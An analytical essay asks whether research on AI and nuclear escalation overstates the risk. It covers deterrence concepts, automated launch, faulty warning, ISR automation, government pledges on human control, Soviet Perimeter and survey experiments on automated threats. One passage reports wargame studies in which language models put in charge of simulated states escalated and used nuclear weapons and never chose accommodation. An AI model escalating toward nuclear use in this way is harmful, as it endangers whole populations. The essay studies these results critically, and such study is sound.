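# Does research on AI and nuclear escalation overstate the risk?

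## What the research claims, and what overstating the risk would mean

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the largest of them are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces. Political scientists, think tanks and, more recently, computer scientists have written extensively about whether this makes nuclear war more likely, and most think it does. Sceptics reply that this research overstates the danger, because no government wants a machine to decide on a launch and AI is entering nuclear command slowly and in peripheral roles. Some add that funders and advocates reward alarming results.

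Both camps use the terms of nuclear deterrence. A state deters an attack when its rival expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh any gain from attacking. The rival will expect this only if the state could absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with devastating force, which strategists call second-strike capability. That capability depends on survivability, the chance that enough weapons, and the means to command them, outlast the attack. Missile submarines and mobile missile launchers matter so much because they are hard to find. A counterforce strike targets the other side's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A state that fears a successful counterforce strike may adopt launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report incoming missiles, before the warheads arrive.

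Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. As Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a stable situation can still end in war, but not unless someone chooses it. Much of the worry about AI concerns unintended wars. Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that results from deliberate actions that were not meant to escalate the conflict. For instance, a navy might sink a submarine to win a conventional battle, and the opponent might conclude that its nuclear deterrent is under attack.

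The research constantly refers to two military systems. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack and carry launch orders. In a paper printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, splits command and control into five functions: monitoring the situation, deciding, planning, managing the forces (logistics, maintenance, readiness) and directing them. Launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, is a small part of command and control. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means finding, identifying and following targets, which armies do every day in conventional wars. The two systems overlap because some satellites, links, bases and missiles serve both conventional and nuclear forces,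 an arrangement called entanglement.

In this literature, "AI" mostly means machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, treats AI as one more way of programming a computer and concludes that it could appear anywhere in the nuclear enterprise that already uses computers. His examples range from auto-complete in a clerk's word processor, which is uncontroversial, to the decision to launch, where he finds the use of AI absurd on its face. Nearly every serious proposal falls between these extremes.

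### Three routes to nuclear use

Automated launch is the route familiar from films. A government gives a machine authority to launch, or sets it up to act if the leadership stops responding, and the machine errs. Uncrewed bombers or submarines carrying nuclear weapons also fall under this route, since nobody aboard could stop a mistake. Lin reports that there has been no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision, and several nuclear states have pledged to keep that decision with people.

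When a warning or advice is faulty, a person still has the authority to decide but acts on information that a machine supplies. Software that sorts information or proposes options for that person is called decision support. A rule that keeps a human in the loop requires a person to make a given decision, but it doesn't ensure that the person has good information. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, makes bad information harder to catch. Lin gives an example from November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and the computer reported an attack. A realistic training tape contains the same sensor data that a real attack would produce, so only someone who could look beyond the sensors had grounds for doubt. Lin argues that an AI designed to combine all the sensor data would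 therefore almost certainly have classified the attack as real.

The remaining route to escalation is the automation of conventional forces and of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which requires no AI in nuclear command. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build very capable AI, predicts that AI-based intelligence will make warheads, intercontinental missiles and submarines much easier to locate. A preventive strike would then carry less risk of retaliation, and every nuclear power would have to plan for losing its arsenal. In Horowitz's account, machines speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear defeat before they have time to reason about it, so they adopt launch on warning or give field commanders advance authority to fire nuclear weapons. Escalation can also result from entanglement, where conventional and nuclear forces depend on the same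 systems. In Lin's example, an AI with permission to attack satellites destroys some that guide conventional weapons, and their owner, who also relied on them for its nuclear forces, sees a strategic attack.

The AI does not have to malfunction in any of these conventional cases. A sensor network, for example, weakens deterrence by finding submarines as its designers hoped it would.

### What the evidence consists of

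Nobody can test these claims against a historical record. States have used nuclear weapons in only one conflict, the Second World War, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) counts only a handful of later crises in which their use was remotely plausible. Forecasters therefore lack the data they normally use to calibrate their forecasts. Secrecy hides most of the remaining evidence. According to Lin, it is not publicly known how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable assumed that parts of NC3 already use AI, so some classified operating experience may exist, but outside researchers cannot use it. Horowitz points out that engineers would also lack data, and would have to train an early-warning algorithm on simulated attacks because no large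 collection of real ones exists.

What researchers have instead is expert judgment, scenarios, wargames and analogy.

The Carnegie Endowment's study shows how uncertain expert estimates of nuclear escalation can be. In three workshops in 2024, thirty-six specialists and experienced forecasters considered hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with twenty-five deaths. They estimated the chance that a crisis that had crossed one threshold would cross the next. The thresholds were, in order, a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, regional nuclear use, American nuclear use, and a strike on an American state. The organisers found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty", which they attributed mainly to deep disagreement, exposed by the exercise, about how escalation works. They also cite a March 2022 forecast in which eight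 people with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London within a month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

None of those numbers concerned AI, but *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) includes forecasts about it. Its forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would build a neural network into its NC3 as an essential component by 2028 and that this would be publicly known by 2038. For China the figure was 15%. One forecaster thought adoption was more likely in China (70%) than in the United States (60%), but that it was less likely to become public in China (15% against 35%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 10% for China and 21% for the United States. The published figure therefore depends at least as much on whether adoption would become public as on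 whether it would happen, and it doesn't measure whether adoption would be dangerous.

A good scenario can show how each event in a chain could plausibly lead to the next and where a safeguard might go, but it can't tell us how often the chain would occur. This applies to Lin's scenarios about the satellites and the training tape.

Newspapers have reported figures from wargames played by AI models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five off-the-shelf language models managed simulated countries and could choose actions from trade agreements to nuclear attack. By that summary, all five escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions remained more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers in most of the models. Payne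 (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put newer models through simulated nuclear crises and reports that the nuclear taboo did not hold them back and that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Press coverage said that the models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Payne writes in the abstract that strategic nuclear attack was rare, so most of that use must have stopped short of a strategic attack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

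These experiments measure how a model behaves when somebody has put it in charge. They bear directly on automated launch, which sceptics consider ruled out, and less directly on advice, where a model's tendency to escalate could affect the outcome only through a human adviser and a human leader. They do not address submarine tracking or entangled satellites. Payne himself says that simulation is useful only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. Lamparth and colleagues made a start on this in 2024 by comparing human experts with language models in wargames, and reported that the two behaved differently.

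The remaining evidence is analogy. Horowitz uses two Soviet cases and grants that neither involved AI. In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was wrong and reported a malfunction. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for sending a launch order after the leadership could no longer give one. These cases show what kinds of error computers can bring into nuclear command, but they also show that the danger predates machine learning, which matters when judging how much AI adds. Horowitz also gives an example that points the other way. Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted repeating rifles that already worked, and probably fought worse as a result. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that no body of strategic thought is as rich as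 Cold War deterrence theory, and that strategists worried about AI will keep borrowing from it. They probably will, but nobody has been able to check whether the borrowed concepts fit.

### How alarmed the literature is, and how much it can support

Some evidence, though not much, supports the claim that most of this work expresses alarm. On February 26, 2025, Lin used Perplexity, an AI chatbot that searches the web, to look for works published since 2022 containing the terms "artificial intelligence" and "nuclear weapons", and got several hundred hits. He judged the prevailing sentiment about AI in nuclear weapons systems to be negative, mainly because of fears about strategic stability and accidental or inadvertent escalation.

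Lin reported this in the opening paragraph of an essay, so it would be unfair to read it as a systematic review. He gives no exact count, list of works or rule for scoring their tone, and a chatbot search is hard for anyone else to repeat. More important, he left out articles that the American military wrote or that described its sentiments, and he disregarded applications to arms control and verification. One would expect more favorable opinions in both areas, so his result probably makes the literature as a whole look gloomier than it is. A negative tone also doesn't mean that an author thinks escalation is likely, because people can dread a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough. Lin himself considers the negative sentiments "not unfounded" but thinks they cover only a small part of what analysts should discuss.

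The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review*, which also published Lin's essay, is a smaller sign of the same thing. It describes the contributors as collectively pessimistic about stability in the short to medium term.

Horowitz, who wrote for that roundtable, is blunter about the evidence than the other contributors. He doubts that anyone can yet defend "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about how better algorithms will affect nuclear stability. He finds the arguments for and against danger equally logical. Machines may misread sensors, but armed forces test their systems, want them to work, and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. Surveillance may expose mobile missiles, but an attacker would have to track many of them at once and hit them before they moved. Faster war may rush leaders, although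 recognizing a launch sooner may give them back some minutes. He observes that many of the alarming arguments assume states will act against their own obvious interest in keeping control of escalation.

Horowitz responds with a conditional forecast, which he presents as theory. Users tend to trust a new technology too much, then too little, before their trust matches its performance. Nuclear risk is highest in the overconfident period, when countries unsure of their second-strike capability have more reason to gamble on immature AI than countries confident in theirs. This forecast shifts the debate from AI in general to particular states at particular times.

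His verdict is of limited help to sceptics, because if the record cannot support even a weak claim that AI raises nuclear risk, it also cannot support a claim that the added risk is small. Both sides are left with reasoning about mechanisms, some of which are easier to defend than others.

### Four charges in one word

"Overstated" can mean at least four things, and people who use the word often slide between them.

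Overstating the risk may mean giving too high a probability. This is the plainest reading but the hardest to establish, because most of the warnings don't include a probability. Long comes close to making this claim on one narrow point, false alarms in missile warning. American missile warning already combines infrared and radar data with a high degree of automation, and he considers the risk of a false alarm from AI "likely modest" compared with the risk from the existing system.

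Overstating the risk may mean that researchers stress the wrong route to nuclear war. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, criticises researchers and policymakers for fixating on the fear that a government will delegate a launch decision to AI. Its author expects no government to do so, in part because political leaders do not give away the biggest decision of their lives. But the commentary also argues that AI is making nuclear war more likely through arms racing, misperception and weapons that leave leaders less time to respond. Quoting only the first half as proof that the risk is exaggerated would therefore misrepresent the argument.

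A third complaint is that the research leaves out AI's benefits. Long expects AI to help with maintenance, logistics and handling large volumes of satellite images, and thinks it might prevent targeting errors like the one that led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, recommends using AI simulations to find fragile assumptions before a crisis exposes them, and calls refusing to use them a risk in itself. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study escalation, though he thinks taking people out of launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. Research could describe every danger correctly and still overstate the net risk if it ignored these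 benefits.

Overstating the risk may also mean that authors are more certain than their evidence allows. Horowitz's verdict best supports this charge. Even if the charge is correct, the danger could be larger than anyone has said, because poor evidence leaves open the possibility that the risk is higher or lower than claimed.

All four charges concern the risk that AI adds, not the absolute risk, which is the chance of nuclear war from all causes. Writers who want to convey urgency sometimes conflate the two. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* reports a survey of 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction, on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year over about twenty years.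 If AI added 0.05 percentage points a year, the yearly risk would rise by a fifth from the experts' baseline but double from the superforecasters'. Two people can therefore agree on how much risk AI adds and still disagree about whether the increase is large.

### A sum with invented numbers

The parts of the dispute fit into one line of arithmetic:

**Added yearly risk = the total over all routes of (A × F × N) − B**

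For each route, A is the chance that a state adopts AI in a dangerous way. F is the yearly chance that something fails in a crisis, given such adoption. N is the chance that the failure leads to nuclear use. B is the yearly risk that AI removes, for instance by catching a false alarm that tired operators would have believed. On the conventional and ISR route, "failure" has to include a failure of deterrence, because the machines may be working perfectly. Adding up the routes is a fair approximation if each product is small.

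Every number in the table is invented.

| Route | A: dangerous adoption | F: yearly failure in a crisis | N: failure leads to nuclear use | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated launch | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Faulty warning or advice | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Conventional and ISR automation | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00032 |
| Risk removed (B) | | | | −0.0001 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.00037** |

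The total, about one chance in 2,700 a year, is not an estimate of the risk, because other inputs would give other totals and no source supplies the right ones. The sum is useful for showing how much each argument would change the total. If the sceptics are entirely right about automated launch, the first row goes to zero and the total falls from 0.00037 to 0.00032, or by about 14%. On these figures, most of the risk would remain even though the sceptics would have won the most famous part of the argument. Someone who thinks that the literature neglects benefits is arguing about B. If B is 0.0005 instead of 0.0001, the total drops slightly below zero, which means that AI makes nuclear war less likely.

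Overconfidence means giving too narrow a range around a figure. In the row for warning and advice, if adoption stays at 0.5 and F and N could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred. An author who presented any single figure from that range as a finding would overstate what they knew, whether the figure was alarming or reassuring.

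The table's one serious defect is that it treats the rows as independent. Better submarine tracking belongs in the conventional row, but it also lowers a state's confidence in its second strike, which on Horowitz's theory tempts the state to automate its warning and launch systems. If this raised the figure for adoption of automated launch from 0.01 to 0.1, the total would more than double, to 0.00082, even if the launch machinery were just as reliable as before.

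## Will nuclear states automate the decision to launch?

The sum above used an invented chance of 0.01 that a state would automate its launch decision in a dangerous way. Sceptics think the real chance is close to zero. Their argument, assembled from several authors, runs like this:

1. Leaders want to control whether a war escalates.
2. Armed forces don't field weapons that they can't trust.
3. Governments have promised to keep nuclear use under human control.
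4. A government is therefore unlikely to let a machine decide on a launch.

The premises describe some nuclear states much better than others, but the conclusion is supposed to cover all nine. Any one of them could start a nuclear war by itself.

### Why leaders and armed forces would refuse

In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi says Soviet leaders, American presidents and Mao Zedong all had strong reasons to avoid using nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who directed arms control policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, doesn't expect AI to change that. He also regards the decision to launch as political, because a president has to judge whether the enemy's people would fight on and what would follow at home. If the decision were only a calculation, he argues, the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without AI.

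That last remark deserves more weight than Vaddi gives it. A computer that launches weapons when a sensor reading crosses a threshold needs no machine learning, and governments have been able to build one for decades. As far as the public knows, only the Soviet Union came close to doing so. The others evidently held back for reasons other than technology, so better technology will not necessarily lead them to automate the decision.

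One could reply that the old machines were too crude for anyone to want to defer to them. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, would already take a Waymo robotaxi over an average human driver, and he expects AI to do many things better than people in five or ten years. That might give leaders a reason, absent in 1980, to defer to a machine. Vaddi concedes that AI may well outperform sleep-deprived analysts at intelligence and targeting work, but he does not extend that concession to the final decision.

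The premise about armed forces comes mainly from Horowitz. He notes that systems containing AI are hard to validate, which already slows their adoption in the United States, and he expects the standard to be far higher for anything that can launch a nuclear weapon. The B-21 bomber fits this expectation. In 2016 Robin Rand, then head of the Air Force's Global Strike Command, said the plan was for the B-21 to be crewed and that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

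But a military that rejects weapons it distrusts can still trust a bad weapon and field it. Nobody can test a launch system against a real nuclear attack. And during the overconfident period that Horowitz describes, militaries would be least likely to distrust such a system, even though they would most need to.

### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear states. Several come from papers for review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

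| Who | When and where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022, Defence AI Strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022, joint NPT paper | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States | October 2022, Nuclear Posture Review | "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" |
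| United States and China | November 2024, Biden–Xi meeting | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US Congress | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions |
| China | November 2025, arms control white paper | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility", with all relevant weapons under human control |
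| India | February 2026, Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| United States | May 2026, NPT report | "informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use will involve a human in the loop "in all cases" |
| Russia | 2026, NPT report (machine translation) | human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
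| Pakistan | Undated reply to a UN resolution on military AI | human control over nuclear use is "a principle Pakistan supports" |
| Israel, North Korea | No statement listed | |

In the ChinaTalk interview, Chris McGuire, who worked for the National Security Commission on AI and then at the White House, explains how the American sentence came about. The commission's 2021 final report recommended restrictions on AI in nuclear decisions. When McGuire suggested that summer that the government rule out AI for nuclear decision-making, Pentagon officials thought it odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks the sentence got into the review almost because they had more pressing matters to argue about.

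The officials were puzzled because they had no wish to automate a launch, as the sceptics would predict. But a government's promise not to do something it already doesn't want to do is weak evidence of how it would act if it changed its mind. For the United States, at least, the pledge adds little evidence beyond the Pentagon's own attitude.

The Biden administration then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China, and got a shorter one. According to the Chinese account of the November 2024 meeting, which Lin quotes, the two presidents stressed "human control, instead of AI" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi would not call this an agreement, but he considers it a success that both governments' accounts included the same sentence. McGuire adds that China rarely says anything on nuclear policy. Vaddi seems to misremember the earlier sequence, though. He recalls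 Britain and France adopting versions of the American commitment later in 2022, but the British strategy and the joint paper both came out before the American review.

The promises differ in what they cover. The American and joint texts of 2022 also cover actions that inform a decision, while Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision itself. Pakistan supports a principle and urges other nuclear states to endorse it, which is slightly less than a promise about its own weapons. But like the United States, Britain and France, it endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, and that document repeats the language of the joint paper. According to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, India and China have not endorsed the declarations from these summits.

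Russia's position is the least clear. In December 2024 it called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint, but opposed writing "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. This objection may be convenient for Russia, but it has some merit. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also found limited clarity about national positions and the meaning of key terms.

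The factsheet doesn't include Israel or North Korea, but either government may have addressed the subject. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly make promises about how it would control them.

Nobody can check these promises. In earlier arms control, satellites could observe missile silos and submarines under construction, but Lin points out that they can't see what a computer is doing. An inspector would have to examine the code running on it, and a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". In July 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that there were still no agreed definitions, and no active talks among the major nuclear states about putting the principle into practice. That same month, Nobel laureates and policy experts convened by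 the Vatican called for a treaty against "reckless" uses of AI in nuclear operations (Arms Control Association, 2026). In their Rome Declaration, they affirmed that an automated system should never make the final launch decision. The declaration binds no government, and a treaty on those lines would face the verification problem Lin describes.

McGuire, who first suggested the American pledge, seems not to expect it to hold throughout a nuclear war. He wants the president to make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he says there are no guarantees after that, and AI might make further decisions, potentially including some about nuclear use. Vaddi imagines a president who approves one war plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the region strike their targets without further approval. He is thinking some thirty years ahead, and no American nuclear delivery system works like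 this today. However, on a plain reading, "in all cases" covers every weapon used, not just the first, and Vaddi reads Congress's phrase about "positive human actions" as requiring field commanders to take part too.

The question could become more pressing sooner than that. The Arms Control Association reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon is revising its guidance to emphasize tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes more. If the United States fields more such weapons, more decisions about using them may fall to people below the president, or to the systems those people rely on.

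### Perimeter and Poseidon

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that all nuclear powers would keep to such a red line. They cite Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, as a precedent.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the Soviet Perimeter system worked. Someone first had to switch it on. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

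Horowitz describes the end of the sequence a little differently in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The system notified the General Staff and waited for a response. If none came, it transferred authority to local commanders and fired communication rockets that carried the launch order. He notes disagreement about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

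Whether Perimeter counts as automated launch depends on how much choice the officer in the bunker had. If he could weigh the situation and refuse, the system automated only the transfer of authority, and a person still decided whether to launch. If his job was to pass on an order that the rockets would broadcast anyway, his presence made little difference. Published descriptions are consistent with both readings.

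This also matters for the pledges. The Pentagon's 2012 definition puts a human in the loop when a person must select and authorize a weapon's targets, and on the loop when a person can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. A version of Perimeter in which the last officer is free to decide whether to launch would arguably count as human control over the decision. But it would fit badly with both Britain's promise of political control and the strict oversight by the highest political leadership that Russia claimed in 2026.

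Perimeter counts only partly against the sceptics' argument that leaders will not automate the launch decision because they want to control escalation. Soviet leaders wanted control as much as anyone, yet they built a machine to act after their deaths, when they would have no control left to lose. The wish for control is still a good reason to expect that a living leader will not hand over the decision, but it is weak evidence about what he will arrange for after his death.

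The United States faced the same problem and mostly relied on people to solve it. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. The American system for emergency messages also automated the launch order and its delivery to a commander in the field, but a human had to activate the system first.

Perimeter's current status is unclear. McGuire says only one country really has an automated decision system now, clearly meaning Russia, but he gives no details.

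In 2018 Vladimir Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a massive nuclear warhead. Horowitz considers it more of a torpedo than a platform, and reports controversy over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. If Russia sent a Poseidon to sea only after ordering an attack, a person would already have made the decision to launch, and automation would only steer the weapon. In theory, however, Russia could station one near an enemy coast for years. It would then have to receive an order underwater, where communication is difficult, or act without one. Horowitz reports no evidence of which arrangement Russia intends.

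He also gives the case for such weapons. A state with few nuclear platforms might feel safer, and so have less reason to strike first, if some of them could stay at sea or in the air for months. He expects most countries to refuse them anyway if it meant losing control, but he calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat". Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers.

### The call for an American dead hand

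Lin's statement that nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer the launch decision needs a qualification. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" in *War on the Rocks*, an online defense magazine. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, they argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president much less time to respond, so a first strike could cripple American nuclear command before anyone ordered retaliation. They argued that to keep its deterrent, the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

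Lin may not consider this serious, or he may see a difference between automating retaliation and automating the decision to launch, but it is a published argument by named people who give reasons. He could more easily defend the claim that no government has publicly proposed such a system and very few scholars want one. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argued in 2021 that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, wrote in the same article, "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making."

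In response to Lowther and McGiffin, McGuire argues that an American dead hand would add substantial risk for very little benefit. He says the United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders and has built redundancy into the system. It also trains its forces for a launch order and is confident that they would obey one. He says the situation is different for the Russians, because they don't trust their people to use the weapons and their military is less professional.

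Another problem with the proposal is that a dead hand deters only if the enemy believes it will work, and it gives the enemy a new target. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. An automated response might encourage a strike if the opponent thinks they can disable it.

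McGuire's rejection of a dead hand is the better answer for the United States as he describes it, but it depends on American command and forces surviving an attack. Lowther and McGiffin think their survival is already in doubt. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement because they don't know how fast an attack could disable the system. McGuire himself doubts that submarines can stay hidden over the coming decades. If he is right, there will be less reason to be confident in rejecting a dead hand.

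### Where automation becomes tempting

A little algebra shows why Horowitz expects states that doubt their second strike to accept unreliable machines more readily than confident ones.

Let *a* be the yearly chance that an enemy tries a strike on the leadership in the hope of escaping retaliation. Let *b* be the same chance once an automatic response is in place, and *e* the yearly chance that the automatic response fires by mistake. Either event means nuclear war. If the two wars would be about equally ruinous, the size of the loss cancels out, and a leader who wants only to avoid nuclear war gains from automation when

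**a − b > e**

In an invented example, a confident state might have an *a* of 0.0001 and a *b* of half that, so the machine would have to misfire less than once in 20,000 years to be worth having. For a frightened state with *a* at 0.02 and *b* at 0.01, a machine that misfired once in 200 years would still look like an improvement. A frightened government could therefore knowingly accept a system that American testers would reject. This weakens the premise about trust, because the decision depends on how the machine compares with the danger it is supposed to remove.

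A ruler could also lower *a* without automation by giving officers advance authority to retaliate, an option the inequality leaves out. But the ruler must trust those officers, and Horowitz links that trust to the type of regime. Autocrats often fear their own armed forces. They may worry that soldiers who secretly oppose the regime would refuse an order to use nuclear weapons, and an algorithm reduces the number of people who could refuse. He observes that democracies such as the United States, Britain and Israel regularly describe their trained personnel as the key to their military success.

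Autocracy can push a state towards automation or away from it. A ruler who hoards power may be reluctant to hand any of it to a machine. Horowitz allows for this and expects autocracies to be sceptical at first, but he thinks distrust of their own people could lead them to embrace AI increasingly.

The temptation to automate launch decisions should be strongest where a government doubts its ability to retaliate and also distrusts its soldiers. Horowitz names North Korea, "or even Pakistan", as states that may see themselves as highly vulnerable. He suggests that Russia is interested in uncrewed submarines and bombers because its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Rendall and colleagues likewise think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

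The theory fits Perimeter, but Horowitz knew about Perimeter when he wrote, so the case doesn't test the theory. It does show that confidence in a second strike has to include confidence in command. The Soviet Union had plenty of missiles, and a system that checks whether the leadership is still answering makes sense only if the worry was that nobody would be left to order their use. Horowitz himself treats the prediction as still to be tested by events in the coming years.

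He warns that states less sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack may be less willing to join an agreement on human control, because an automatic trigger is worth more to them. The clearest and most detailed promises do come from the United States, Britain and France. If he is right, counting signatures will make the world look safer than it is, because the governments readiest to sign are those that were least likely to automate.

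### Whether an automated threat would pay

Fear of a surprise attack is a defensive motive for automating launch. Schwartz and Horowitz looked for an offensive one, starting with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out the window wins, because the other driver knows he can no longer swerve. Similarly, an aggressor might make a nuclear threat more believable by leaving the decision to a computer, which would carry out the threat even though doing so would be suicidal.

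They ran three survey experiments in Britain, with hypotheses registered in advance. The first two surveyed members of the public, 800 in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. The third surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. All participants first read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. This warning didn't mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version with an explicit threat of at least one nuclear strike on Britain or another European country. In one variant, humans kept ordinary control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected the forbidden missiles or aircraft. Members of the public read one variant, chosen at random, while MPs read both in random order.

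In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by 12.3 percentage points compared with an explicit threat under human control. With automation, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% under human control. Respondents also rated the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher with automation.

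In that version, people read an explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment left out this statement because a real system might well include an override. The effect on credibility remained, but the effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs, who saw the milder wording, were harder to impress:

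| MPs' responses | Ambiguous threat | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perceived risk of accidental use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change whether MPs believed the threat or how likely they thought an accident was. But it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought an automated threat gave them an easier excuse for backing down.

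This reveals a small incentive to automate, under favorable conditions. An explicit threat under human control moved MPs by 0.39 points on the 7-point scale, and automation added 0.18. A leader could therefore get about two-thirds of the benefit by making the threat explicit and keeping the launch decision under human control.

The scenario told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and that the automated system was switched on. A real government would struggle to learn this, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty about it could make such threats less effective. Lin's argument about verification also applies here. If nobody can inspect a computer to prove that a state has not automated its launch, the state will also find it hard to prove that it has, and automation does not strengthen a threat if the other side is unaware of it.

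Finally, the study measured how the targets of a threat would respond, but did not ask anyone in a position to make such a threat whether they would accept the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude from the MPs' disbelief that the incentives are "somewhat limited", and they stress that a threat's usefulness is no reason for states to adopt these systems. The result gives some reason to doubt that leaders will always want to keep their freedom to decide, but little reason to expect Russia to automate a strike on London.

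### Which states the argument covers

The sceptics' argument is strong for the United States, Britain and France, because automating a launch would go against these governments' interests and, as far as anyone knows, they have not done it despite having been able to for decades. The pledges add modest support. The main uncertainty is what would happen after the first nuclear weapon went off.

The case that India and China will keep humans in control of the launch decision is reasonably good, though it relies more on brief statements. For Israel, the case rests almost entirely on inference from the country's confidence in its own forces. The case is weaker for Pakistan, which supports the principle of human control but may feel vulnerable enough to want an exception.

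Russia has already built something close to an automated response, and may want uncrewed nuclear weapons. The sceptics can fairly claim only that a Russian leader will not hand over the decision while he is alive and in contact with his forces. They can claim very little about North Korea, because the factsheet lists no promise from it and, according to Horowitz's theory, the country has both motives that make automation attractive.

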